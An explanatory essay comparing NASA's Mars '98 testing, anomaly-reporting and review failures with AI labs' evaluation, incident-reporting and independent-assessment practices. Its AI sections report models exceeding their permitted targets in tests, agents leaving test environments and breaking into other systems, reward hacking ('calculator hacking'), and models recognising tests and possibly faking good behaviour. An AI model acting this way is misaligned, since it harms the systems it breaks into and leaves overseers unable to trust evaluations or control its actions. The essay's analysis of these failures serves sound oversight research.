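The board also rated how well the project had verified 44 functions that the mission needed between launch and its first transmissions from the ground. The project had verified 27 of them by testing and 13 by analysis, and the board judged the work inadequate for 5 of the tested functions and 8 of the analyzed ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of analysis, because engineers often used it where testing was hardest, as in the last minutes of the descent. Touchdown sensing was among the five functions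 that the board judged inadequately tested.

A weak test can also leave errors in a model undiscovered. Engineers tested the temperature control of the lander's propulsion system in a vacuum chamber, but they used too few instruments and their thermal model contained an error. As a result, they did not notice major design mistakes until after launch. They corrected one, which affected heaters in the engines, before the lander reached Mars. Because of another, investigators worried that fuel had drained unevenly from the tanks during the descent.

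NASA caught a similar problem in the International Space Station's US laboratory module before launch. *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, by Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, describes how engineers powered up the whole module and ran it through a typical day of operations, and its main computers crashed. The engineers traced the crash to the software laboratory's inaccurate simulation of the module's data traffic. They corrected the software and tested it again before the module flew.

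### The tests that Deep Space 2 skipped

Each of the two Deep Space 2 probes had to survive an impact shock of up to about 60,000 times Earth's gravity in its rear section and about 30,000 times in the section that would bury itself in the ground. The Casani board noted that calculations are unreliable at such forces, which leaves impact tests as the only dependable check.

The project ran more than 50 impact tests but never fired a complete, powered-on probe into the ground. It had planned such a test but deleted it midway through the project, partly because of the schedule and partly because managers thought the hardware would be more useful in tests that did not destroy it. The electronics were off during the impact tests, and many of the radio parts tested did not work electrically, so engineers could check whether a part had broken loose but not whether the radio would still transmit.

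The radio needed testing more than most parts, because the project had abandoned the original radio design late in development. The replacement was not ready in time for impact tests of the whole probe. The project also had no air gun suitable for firing a probe inside its protective shell, so engineers fired the rear section at a flat plate of shell material instead.

The antenna had to work on Mars, where the air pressure is less than 1 percent of Earth's. In such thin air, the strong electric field at the antenna's sharp tips could have ionised the surrounding carbon dioxide and weakened the signal. Engineers analysed this risk but never tested the antenna at Martian pressure. They had not tested Polar Lander's own main antennas at that pressure either.

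The batteries that flew arrived too late for impact tests. Engineers accepted them because they had tested eight cells from an earlier batch of the same design. One of the eight was damaged internally but did not fail completely. Eight cells are too few to establish reliability. Even if three in ten cells failed on impact, all eight in a sample would survive about 6 percent of the time.

Engineers could not switch on a probe once they had sealed it in its shell, so they could not confirm that either probe still worked after final assembly, after launch vibration or before its release at Mars. The board thought this design might suit a proven device produced in quantity, but not a first demonstration of new technology.

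The board found four plausible explanations for the loss of the probes and could not choose between them. The probes might have bounced off hard ground, their electronics or batteries might have failed on impact, their antennas might have failed in the thin air, or a probe might have come to rest on its side. The Young team concluded that the probes were not adequately tested and were not ready for launch. The project team said it could not have tested the new radio properly without missing the launch with Polar Lander.

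Managers at JPL and NASA headquarters knowingly agreed to delete the probes' impact test, whereas nobody realised that Polar Lander's software was missing a requirement. The managers therefore accepted the risk deliberately, but they still lacked the information the test would have provided. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, pointed out that without the test NASA had not fully validated the probes' new technologies on the ground, and that losing the probes meant it could not validate those technologies in flight either.

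### What the board recommended

The Casani board recommended (R18) that JPL reinforce the principle of "test as you fly, and fly as you test". A project that needed to depart from it would have to assess the departure carefully and add another safeguard, such as independent validation. The project would also have to record the departure in its risk plan, get senior managers' agreement and report it at reviews.

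Recommendation R21 called for stress testing and fault injection of a spacecraft's software in a suitable simulation. Stress testing pushes a system towards its limits, and fault injection deliberately introduces errors, such as a false sensor signal, to see how the system responds. The board also advised testers to assume that the software contained an error and to look for conditions that could break it. It said they should rerun an important test if a setup mistake had spoiled it or if engineers had changed any of the hardware or software involved.

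The advice about repeating tests applies most directly to Polar Lander, because engineers already knew that faulty wiring had spoiled the leg test. Fault injection could have revealed the error without moving the legs, but only if someone had thought to simulate a brief signal rather than the permanent one the project had already simulated. R18 might have changed less on Deep Space 2 unless JPL had insisted on the additional safeguard, because managers there had discussed and approved leaving out the test.

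Gill and colleagues propose a more detailed procedure for Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. For each planned test, engineers would record every difference between the test and flight as an exception in a shared database, work out what problems it could hide, and pass the remaining risk to managers. If engineers changed the software after a test, they would decide whether the earlier results still applied. NASA has no agency-wide standard for such testing. Programmes often record the gaps and accept the risks near the end of development, when they have little time or money left to do anything else.

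### Differences between tested and released AI models

AI labs also have to know exactly what they have tested. A model's behaviour depends on its training, its instructions, the tools it can use, how long it may reason and the safeguards the lab places around it. Evaluators who test an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training is complete, are like engineers who test an earlier version of a spacecraft's software.

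A lab may also have good reason to test a different configuration from the one it releases. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI created a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time, while the model GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards it uses in its products. This is a sensible way to study the model itself, but the 48 percent does not show how often the product would have overstepped. A test with the safeguards on would measure that, but would reveal less about what the model might do if they failed.

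Test settings affect capability scores too. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) covered changes to the scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said that a lab could quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions, which would help its marketing. Fortune suggested that this might explain the changes. Reuel and Hardy also criticised the model's system card for giving little detail about an internal test of false statements and omitting even the number of questions. Without such details, outsiders cannot judge how closely a test matches the product people use.

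Labs can build tests from the real use of earlier models, an advantage over NASA, which could not observe a Mars landing before attempting one. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that use challenging requests from OpenAI's production services. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, OpenAI's production-based evaluations in December 2025 revealed "calculator hacking", a flaw that GPT-5.1 had acquired in training. But old requests are an imperfect guide to a new model, because people may give a more capable model different work.

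### Models that recognise a test

Some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested, and a model that does so may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw such signs in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were unusual. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the finding as an urgent reason to make its scenarios more realistic.

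Changes in how often models mention being tested are hard to interpret. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Forkast reported Apollo's warning that the newer model might recognise tests less often, or recognise them just as often but show it less. Forkast argued that other results pointed to the second explanation.

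OpenAI has acknowledged that a model's ability to recognize tests limits the company's conclusions. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to explain which alignment tests it had built after training. It added that observing no failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider the signs that the model had recognized tests.

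*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this objection to a test in which OpenAI placed a second, unauthorised solution outside the problem the model was meant to solve. A model that left this solution alone might have respected the limits of its task, or might have recognised it as bait. The post could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was faking good behaviour, but that is not evidence that it was.

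Passing a test is uninformative if the system would have passed even with the fault present. Polar Lander's leg test of June 1998 could not have revealed a false signal, because the sensors were miswired and the software could not receive any signal from them. Similarly, a model that always behaves well when it recognises a test will pass whether or not it would misbehave elsewhere. The board's advice to repeat a test after any change also applies to a lab that tests a checkpoint and then trains it further.

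The two problems are less alike in their causes and remedies. The wiring error had nothing to do with the software under test, and technicians could detect it by pushing on a footpad and confirm the repair by pushing again. Test recognition depends on the model being tested, happens only some of the time and may not affect the model's behaviour. Evaluators have no obvious equivalent of the footpad check, with a correct response known in advance, to confirm that their test is working. They can make their scenarios more realistic, and Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI found far lower rates of test recognition in its production-based evaluations than in its usual pre-release tests. But Apollo's warning applies to those lower rates too, since a model may recognise a test without showing it.

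## Recording, reporting and pursuing warning signs

When testing misses a fault, engineers may still find it from the way the system behaves in use. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators could see in April 1999 that something was wrong with their figures for the spacecraft's small thruster firings, about five months before it reached Mars on 23 September. They discussed the problem by email but never entered it in JPL's formal system for reporting anomalies, so nobody had the job of solving it.

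### Why the orbiter kept firing its thrusters

The orbiter used reaction wheels, which are flywheels inside the spacecraft, to control where it pointed. Speeding up a wheel in one direction turns the spacecraft in the other. If an outside force keeps twisting the spacecraft, the wheels have to keep spinning faster to hold it steady, until they approach their limit. The spacecraft then fires small thrusters to stay steady while the wheels slow down. Engineers call this angular momentum desaturation.

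On the orbiter, the outside force was sunlight, which exerts a slight pressure on whatever it hits. The orbiter had a single solar array on one side, so the pressure tended to turn it. Mars Global Surveyor, which the same navigators were already flying, had symmetrical arrays and much less of this problem. The navigators assumed the two spacecraft were similar. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the first of the Stephenson board's two reports, found that the orbiter fired its thrusters to counter this turning 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected.

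Engineers originally planned to cancel the effect of the sunlight by turning the orbiter 180 degrees every day. They later decided that it did not need this "barbecue" mode and removed it from the flight plan, but nobody told the navigators. The thrusters could keep the wheels within their limits without it, but each firing also pushed the whole spacecraft slightly off its path.

### How the wrong units affected navigation

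After each firing, the orbiter sent data about it to Earth. A ground program called Small Forces used these data to calculate the impulse, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote the result to a file. JPL's navigators used the file to work out how the firing had changed the orbiter's path. The file's specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote the impulse in pound-seconds, a unit 4.45 times as large.

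Suppose that a firing delivered an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds. The file would contain the number 1, which is correct in pound-seconds, and the navigation software would treat it as 1 newton-second:

1 ÷ 4.45 ≈ 0.22

The navigators therefore counted only about 22 percent of the firing's true effect. The orbiter weighed 629 kilograms at launch, so this firing would change its speed by about 7.1 millimetres per second, but the navigators would allow for only 1.6. An object drifting at the missing 5.5 millimetres per second would move about 47 kilometres in 100 days, and the orbiter fired its thrusters many times on the way to Mars.

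The orbiter's own computer did the same calculation correctly, in metric units, and routinely sent the results to Earth. The navigators did not learn about these results until long after launch. The Stephenson board thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have uncovered the error.

Accounts differ on how the wrong units got into the program. The board recommended more training for its developers in following the specification. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compares this with two other explanations. The journalist James Oberg wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that JPL had never specified the units. The developers said that the specification did require metric units, but that they had started from Mars Global Surveyor's software. An earlier team had built the conversion factor of 4.45 into one of its equations without explaining it clearly in the code. The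 orbiter's thrusters were a different size, so the developers had to change the equation. The manufacturer supplied the new one in English units, and the developers did not recognise the conversion factor in the old one.

If the developers' account is right, the error resembles the one in Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software. In each case, earlier engineers had included a necessary safeguard or conversion without recording its purpose, and later engineers left it out. A complete test of the ground software, from the thruster data to the navigators' results, could have exposed the wrong units, but the board found no sign that anyone had run one.

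### Why tracking did not reveal the error

Navigators measured the orbiter's distance by timing radio signals, and its speed towards or away from Earth by the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency caused by motion. Neither method directly measures sideways movement. Most of the thrust in these firings was at right angles to the line between the orbiter and Earth, so the navigators could observe only a small part of its effect.

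Most of the thrust was also at right angles to the orbiter's direction of travel, so it pushed the orbiter sideways off its expected path and brought it closer to Mars than the navigators had calculated.

The navigators noticed the observable part of the error in the Doppler data but did not fully understand it, because they knew little about how the spacecraft controlled its orientation. As the orbiter approached Mars, they calculated its path in three ways, using distance measurements, Doppler measurements, and both together. The calculation from Doppler data alone consistently put the orbiter closer to Mars, and the navigators never resolved the disagreement.

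Another tracking method might have settled the matter, but it was not ready when Climate Orbiter arrived at Mars. JPL planned to use it for Polar Lander, tracking the lander and a spacecraft already orbiting Mars at nearly the same time to help show where the lander was relative to the planet. In its second report for NASA, the board judged that it was a considerable risk to rely on tracking a single spacecraft from Earth, because small errors could build up unseen during the long journey.

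### Five months of warnings

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the thruster files because the files had formatting errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation. Instead, Lockheed Martin emailed the navigators when the thrusters were firing, and the navigators estimated the effect themselves. Engineers corrected the files in April 1999. Within a week, it was apparent that the new files underestimated how far the firings were pushing the orbiter off its path.

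The formatting errors had concealed the more serious one and delayed the investigation. Leveson argues that they should also have made people suspect the software. Instead, the team relied on the corrected files without additional manual checks or an alternative calculation.

Through the spring and summer, navigators reported the discrepancies only informally. On 8 September they calculated the orbiter's fourth course correction, which it carried out a week later. Their estimates of its closest distance from Mars then began to fall.

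| Stage | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the correction on 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before the engine firing on 23 September | As low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude considered survivable | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

Every estimate made before the loss was above the 80-kilometre limit, so each one alone suggested that the orbiter would survive. The trend was much more worrying, because the estimate had fallen by at least 56 kilometres and then by at least 40 more, leaving a margin of only 30 kilometres. The board found that the navigators had not done enough statistical analysis to know how far the true path might be from their estimate.

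The orbiter started its main engine at 09:00:46 Universal Time on 23 September. Controllers expected to lose its signal when it passed behind Mars, but the signal disappeared 49 seconds early and never returned. The orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went back into orbit around the Sun.

On 27 September the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies in the thruster data, and within two days they had found the units error. The loss had given everyone a reason to concentrate on the problem, which they had lacked in April, but the speed of the discovery suggests that the error was not especially hard to find once the two groups looked for it together.

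### Why the team did not raise the orbiter's path

The mission plan allowed for a fifth course correction if needed. This correction could have raised the orbiter to a safer altitude shortly before the main engine firing. Team members discussed it in the final hours but did not carry it out.

They were not prepared to carry out the manoeuvre. Nobody had completed the analysis, tests and procedures for it, or set criteria for deciding when to use it. The orbiter was already following a stored sequence of commands for entering orbit, which left no time to send new commands, carry them out and check the result.

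The team was also worried about Polar Lander. After entering orbit, the orbiter was to spend several weeks skimming the upper atmosphere to slow down, and it had to finish in time to relay the lander's data in December. A different first orbit could have made this take too long. The team did not fully understand that it was choosing between a late relay and no relay, which would have been far worse. The project had fuel in reserve and some spare time for slowing down, and could have used both to aim the orbiter higher above Mars from the start.

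The board also criticised the project for leaving out its scientists, who knew most about Mars. JPL had successfully navigated spacecraft between planets for 30 years, and the board found a widespread belief that "Orbiting Mars is routine". People who believed this had little reason to prepare an emergency manoeuvre.

The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories* puts more of the blame on managers. It says they refused to respond to the navigators' concerns until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". The Stephenson board instead reported that the navigators did not communicate their concerns effectively and that the spacecraft team did not understand them. The article is a weaker source on the details, since it puts the units error at a factor of about three and the orbiter a few hundred kilometres too low. But if managers did ask for proof, the navigators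 could hardly have supplied it, because the tracking data showed so little of the sideways movement.

### Emails in place of anomaly reports

JPL's formal procedure for problems like this one was the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly process. Engineers were supposed to write up anything unexpected so that others could interpret it and pass it upwards until someone resolved it. Nobody wrote such a report about the thruster files. The board found that some team members did not recognise the purpose of the process, and that the operations project had no mission assurance manager to make sure people used it. In its second report, the board placed this failure to report and follow up problems "at the heart of the mission's navigation mishap".

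A formal report stays open until somebody closes it, and managers can see how many are open and for how long. An email can convey the same facts faster, but the recipient can agree that something looks odd and go back to other work. The navigators were flying three missions at once, which made them more likely to put off investigating an unexplained discrepancy that seemed small.

Leveson found the same habit in other accidents. Engineers preparing a Titan rocket to launch a Milstar military satellite in April 1999 entered a wrong constant in the guidance software, so the software reported that the rocket was not rotating when it should have sensed the Earth's rotation. A guidance engineer at the launch site noticed, left a voicemail for Lockheed Martin in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday.

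Two engineers in Denver heard the voicemail, including the one who had originally specified the values. They telephoned the supervisor, who had just returned and could not find the email from the engineer who had seen the problem. By the time he called back, the engineer who had specified the values had left the room. Nobody in Denver ever spoke to her directly. The rocket launched on 30 April and left the satellite in a useless orbit.

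People at the launch site had been unsure how to report the reading because it counted as a "concern" and not a "deviation". In 1998, NASA and the European Space Agency lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory, for four months. After earlier trouble, engineers had recommended a full review of the ground software and procedures, but the operations team gave other tasks a higher priority and had not done the review before the accident.

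Leveson studied five accidents and found that in four of them, people had bypassed the formal system for reporting anomalies and used email or voicemail. The report on the fifth, the explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket, did not discuss anomaly reporting. She pointed out that people usually have a reason for avoiding a system, and that the investigators had not looked for it. The forms may have been slow or awkward to use. In her view, reporting a problem should take little more effort than adding another recipient to an email.

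The Stephenson board compared eight investigations and studies, and listed poor communication in five of them but problem reporting in only two. The difference may partly reflect how the investigators classified their findings, since a warning that reaches the wrong person can count as a failure of either.

### One root cause and eight contributing causes

The Stephenson board named the failure to use metric units as the single root cause of the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. NASA's rules at the time defined a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain of events that policy, procedure or an individual could have controlled. Under that definition, the root cause is the earliest such mistake, whether or not it was the most important.

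The board then listed eight contributing causes. There were too few navigators, they did not know the spacecraft well, and they had modelled the thruster firings wrongly without realising it. The team had not made the fifth course correction. Systems engineers had not properly managed the change from development to operations, and the project's groups had communicated poorly. Training was inadequate, as were the checks on the ground software.

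A week after Mars Climate Orbiter was lost, Edward Weiler, who headed NASA's space science office, also said that "the problem here was not the error" in units but the failure of NASA's checks to detect it, according to JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999). NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for training staff, quotes Tom Gavin of JPL making the same point, that it is "unfair to rely on any one person."

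What happened to Polar Lander supports this view. Before it arrived, the navigators corrected the software error that was the root cause of the first loss. This prevented the same mistake from happening again, and the lander reached Mars on the right path. It then probably crashed because of an unrelated error, which the correction did not protect against.

The evidence that the units error caused the loss is stronger than the evidence that formal reporting would have caught the error in time. Engineers could rerun the calculation with the correct units and obtain an altitude at which the orbiter would not survive, but nobody can test whether a formal anomaly report in the summer of 1999 would have changed the outcome. The board wrote only that disciplined reporting "may have" led the team to the discrepancy, and a busy manager could have closed a report as easily as ignored an email.

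### The landing without telemetry

The orbiter's navigators had evidence of a fault and did not pursue it. On Polar Lander, managers gave up some evidence in advance by deciding that the lander would send no telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft makes of its own condition, during entry, descent and landing.

One of the project's rules for staying within its budget was to spend nothing on work that did not directly help the lander reach the surface safely. Telemetry would not have helped, because the landing sequence lasted only about five and a half minutes, too short for controllers on Earth to receive a warning and respond. Senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed to leave the telemetry out.

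In its report for JPL, the Casani board called this decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the programme. The project had to land one spacecraft, whereas the Mars programme intended to keep sending landers, and losing one without any clue to the cause put the next ones at risk. The information would have been most valuable to people who were not paying for it, so a project manager with a capped budget had no reason to fund it.

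Missing data made the lander's loss harder to explain than the orbiter's. Investigators had tracking data for the orbiter until it disappeared, and engineers identified the units error within six days. Investigators had no such data for the lander and could not confirm their best explanation. The lander could transmit directly to Earth only through an antenna that had to be pointed accurately. The project had decided against a simpler antenna that did not need aiming, which might have sent some information if the lander had come down at an odd angle.

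The Stephenson board thought that the Mars programme could have paid for the landing telemetry itself. It recommended that programmes provide enough money for such needs and that spacecraft carry full instrumentation for every critical phase of flight. It also recommended that a programme representative periodically review each mission's decisions for savings that harmed later missions. The Casani board's main recommendation for the lander planned for 2001 was to add telemetry during the landing.

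### Getting people to raise and follow up concerns

Before Polar Lander's arrival, the Stephenson board told the project's managers to encourage their staff to be sceptics and to "forcefully elevate any issue" as high in the organisation as necessary. Anyone who raised a concern was to be kept informed until it was formally closed. The board also suggested that the whole team meet for 15 minutes every morning, and asked the team to review its current anomalies and write formal reports on them.

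The board found that the orbiter's loss had made members of the lander team defensive with one another, which was discouraging them from raising concerns. Some of the lander's navigators also did not know that the project was considering a different landing site. A failure can make reporting worse just when managers most want it to improve, because people expect blame, and a new procedure alone would not change that.

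One concern from that period did lead to action. The board warned that the lander's engines might be too cold to fire properly. The hydrazine fuel freezes at about 1 or 2 degrees Celsius, and the catalyst that decomposes it works poorly below about 7 degrees. The board asked engineers to check their calculations and decide when to switch on the heaters. The engineers corrected the catalyst heating before the lander arrived. The concern was specific, came from people the project could not ignore, and had a deadline.

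For NASA as a whole, the Stephenson board recommended making the reporting system easier to use and training people to use it. Staff should be able to raise problems without fear of punishment, and without managers rejecting a concern because a change would cost too much. The board proposed several ways to measure progress:

- the number of reports that staff opened and closed;
- problems that a review board discovered but that team members had already known about and not reported;
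- near-misses, and errors that someone caught just in time.

The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own, because it can rise when a project has more problems or when people become more willing to report them. Counting the problems that staff knew about but did not report is more revealing, because unreported problems were what mattered on the orbiter. The board suggested that outside reviewers talk privately with randomly chosen staff to find such problems. It compared the tracking of near-misses with the practice in civil aviation.

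The Casani board added a recommendation (R7) that when someone raises a concern at a formal review, the project must send them its response so they can judge whether it deals with the problem. That person could not veto the project's decision but could take the matter to more senior managers. This would help when a project closed a concern without understanding it, but it would not have helped the orbiter's navigators, who never put their concern into a formal process.

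Habits were hard to change. NASA's 2009 case study found that many of the orbiter's problems had also contributed to the failure of DART, a 2005 mission to demonstrate an automatic approach to another spacecraft.

### Incident reporting at AI labs

AI labs also see unexpected behaviour that may or may not matter. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, leaves a digital record of its commands, so a lab can collect this evidence much more cheaply than NASA could have collected telemetry from a landing. Someone still has to notice problems in the record and report them.

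In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. OpenAI created its new test after the Hugging Face incident and paused some training after another. These are signs that a lab is pursuing a warning. But outsiders mostly learned of the events from the companies, so they cannot tell how many similar incidents went unnoticed or unpublished.

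The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) said that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argued that an exemption for research put such tests outside the EU's AI Act. If they are right, a lab's legal duties may be weakest during development, when a warning would be most useful. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations.

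Laws in California, New York and the EU now require some developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
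| New York's RAISE Act (2025), in effect from January 2027 | 72 hours | None in the act itself; the state's general labour law applies |
| EU AI Act (2024) and its code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the act since August 2026 |

These rules mostly concern events that are already serious. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control over a model, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A puzzling result in a log, the nearest equivalent of the orbiter's thruster data in April 1999, would usually fall below that threshold, so whether anyone investigates it depends on the lab's own procedures.

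California's law requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, to update the person who made a report every month, and to inform the company's directors and officers every quarter. Like the Casani board's R7, the monthly update lets the person who understands the concern see whether anyone has dealt with it. But the protection is limited to covered employees, and an engineer outside the safety staff may be the first to notice a problem, just as a navigator was better placed than a manager to notice the orbiter's. The EU directive also protects contractors and former staff, and requires feedback within three months.

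Reports to a government may not reach other labs that might have the same problem. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines for these alerts, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. A lab that sends an alert may damage its reputation, while its competitors gain most of the benefit. The Mars programme could have solved a similar problem by paying for Polar Lander's telemetry, but competing labs have no shared programme office to pay for alerts.

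## Independent review

When someone formally raises a concern, someone else has to decide whether the project's answer is good enough. The engineers who built the system know it best, but they have a deadline to meet and may share the mistaken assumption behind the fault. Projects therefore ask outsiders to review their work.

A review's independence depends on who chooses the reviewers, what they are allowed to see, and who decides when a concern is settled. A project team can undermine that independence by picking reviewers who are unlikely to object, showing them a summary instead of the design, or accepting its own answers to their objections. On Mars '98, reviewers raised most of the right concerns, but the project team usually decided for itself when it had dealt with them.

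### The design reviews of Mars '98

The Mars '98 project held preliminary and critical design reviews for each subsystem, such as propulsion. At a critical design review, engineers present the detailed design before they commit to building it. A reviewer with a concern writes an action item, the project answers it in writing, and a manager approves the answer, a step called closure.

The Casani board reported to JPL that the project had no written review plan but had held an appropriate number of reviews, most of them thorough and well documented. The project had made the subsystem reviews less formal to save effort, but specialists still examined the design in detail at most of them. Experts from JPL and elsewhere also held separate peer reviews of some specific problems, such as the mechanisms that unfolded parts of the spacecraft.

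The board concluded that the subsystem reviews had already identified most of the technical issues in the board's report. This is good evidence that the project did not simply lack people looking for problems. However, the important concerns are easier to pick out after a loss, and at the time they were mixed in with many others.

The propulsion review was an exception. By the project's critical design review, engineers had not developed the connections between the propulsion system and its temperature control far enough for anyone to evaluate them. The board thought the project should have held another review once the design was ready. That review could have revealed the heating problems that engineers discovered only in flight.

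### How the project closed concerns

The project formally closed every action item before launch. A mission assurance specialist tracked the items and made sure each had a written answer and the usual approvals. But Lockheed Martin wrote the answers, and the project usually approved them without independent technical advice. Lockheed Martin did not ask the original reviewers, or its own engineers outside the project, to check them.

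When the Casani board reviewed some of the action items related to possible causes of the loss, it found that reviewers had raised the right concerns but the project's actions had not always addressed them. A manager who checked the list before launch would have seen no open items and could not have told from it that some concerns were unresolved.

JPL normally appointed a technical expert from outside the project to chair a subsystem review, but on Mars '98 the Flight System Manager, who was in charge of the spacecraft, chaired all of them. The board wrote that this "may have contributed" to the weak checking of some answers.

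JPL's project team had about ten people and relied on part-time consultants and on JPL specialists it chose. The managers of JPL's engineering departments saw almost none of the work. The board thought the weak checking was unusual for JPL and probably an unintended result of the tight budget. An expert may need days to check an answer properly, and if the answer is right, the project has nothing new to show for the time.

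### The experts who listed the right fault

After losing Climate Orbiter, JPL had 71 days to look for problems in Polar Lander. It brought together more than 50 of its senior technical experts as the Mission Safety and Success Team. To examine the landing, the team built a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure, such as a crash, and branches back through its possible causes. For each cause, the team assessed how well the project had protected the lander.

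The experts' fault tree included a premature touchdown signal, which later became the most likely explanation for the loss of Mars Polar Lander. Lockheed Martin's description of how it had designed and tested the software left them with no concerns. They dated their final report 1 December 1999, two days before the landing.

JPL had also set up a Red Team to check the preparations. It tracked all the work under way before the landing, judged whether the project had fully addressed the recommendations made after the orbiter was lost, and reviewed the experts' analysis. It presented its final report on 23 November, eight days before the date on the experts' report, so the team probably reviewed an unfinished version.

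This was a strong review in most respects. The experts were senior and largely from outside the project, and a recent loss had given them good reason to be suspicious. They worked for JPL, which managed the mission, but there is no sign that they wanted to approve a bad design.

The reviewers lacked direct evidence of how the software behaved and relied on design documents, the test programme and interviews with the people who had developed and operated the lander. Under the project's system requirements, the software had to ignore early touchdown signals, and it had passed its tests. Lockheed Martin's engineers could therefore have described in good faith a safeguard that was missing from the code. Another 50 experts with the same documents might well have reached the same conclusion.

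The concern about touchdown led only to an explanation, whereas the Stephenson board's warning about cold engines, from the same weeks, had led engineers to correct the heating. Running the software with a brief false signal could have shown whether the touchdown concern was justified, as the accidental test on the 2001 lander later did.

The experts could not have tested every fault on their fault tree in ten weeks. A fault tree lists many failures that never happen, so listing the right one does not mean they nearly found it. They would have needed a way to choose which faults to test. One option was to test any fault that could destroy the lander by itself and for which the only reassurance came from the lander's builders, which would have included the touchdown fault.

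### What the boards recommended

The Casani board made four recommendations that would have changed how Mars '98 ran its reviews:

- R6: write a review plan while the mission is still taking shape, and explain how formal and informal reviews will cover all of the project's designs.
- R7: send the project's response back to the person who raised the concern.
- R8: have technical specialists from outside the project chair the subsystem reviews.
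- R9: if a review has not met its objectives, have the reviewers state whether another review or other follow-up is necessary.

R9 would have helped with the propulsion review by giving reviewers a formal way to tell the project that the design was not ready to judge. R7 was the most direct remedy for weak closures, but it would not have been enough for the touchdown fault, because the experts had already received an answer that convinced them. For a fault like this, reviewers also need the realistic tests and deliberate fault injection that the board recommended elsewhere.

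In its second report for NASA, the Stephenson board wanted the agency to review contractors' work more rigorously and in more depth than it had on Climate Orbiter. It wanted line managers, who run a centre's permanent departments, to be accountable for bringing the right people to reviews, asking the right questions and making sure that projects pursued concerns until they were properly resolved. It did not want civil servants to go back to supervising every task.

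Engineers who report to a line manager have a boss outside the project, so they can criticise the project with less risk to their careers. But the board also wanted line managers to be accountable for the success of every mission at their centre. This would give the managers a reason to find problems early, and perhaps also a reason to believe reassurances when a launch was close.

### Outside assessors move into AI labs

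In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to placing outside assessors among its staff and called on other labs to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access".

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements. Apollo Research and Transluce published their own accounts of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

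| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts |
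| What the lab may keep out of the published report | Material in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

### Who chooses the assessors

Each lab selects its own assessors. Anthropic looks for expertise in testing advanced models and for independence, which rules out assessors who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. These precautions are reasonable, but they also let a lab turn down a particular person.

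Money is a smaller problem for METR than for ordinary company auditors, whose clients pay them. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts access to models and free use of them. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If it annoys a lab, it therefore risks its access more than its funding.

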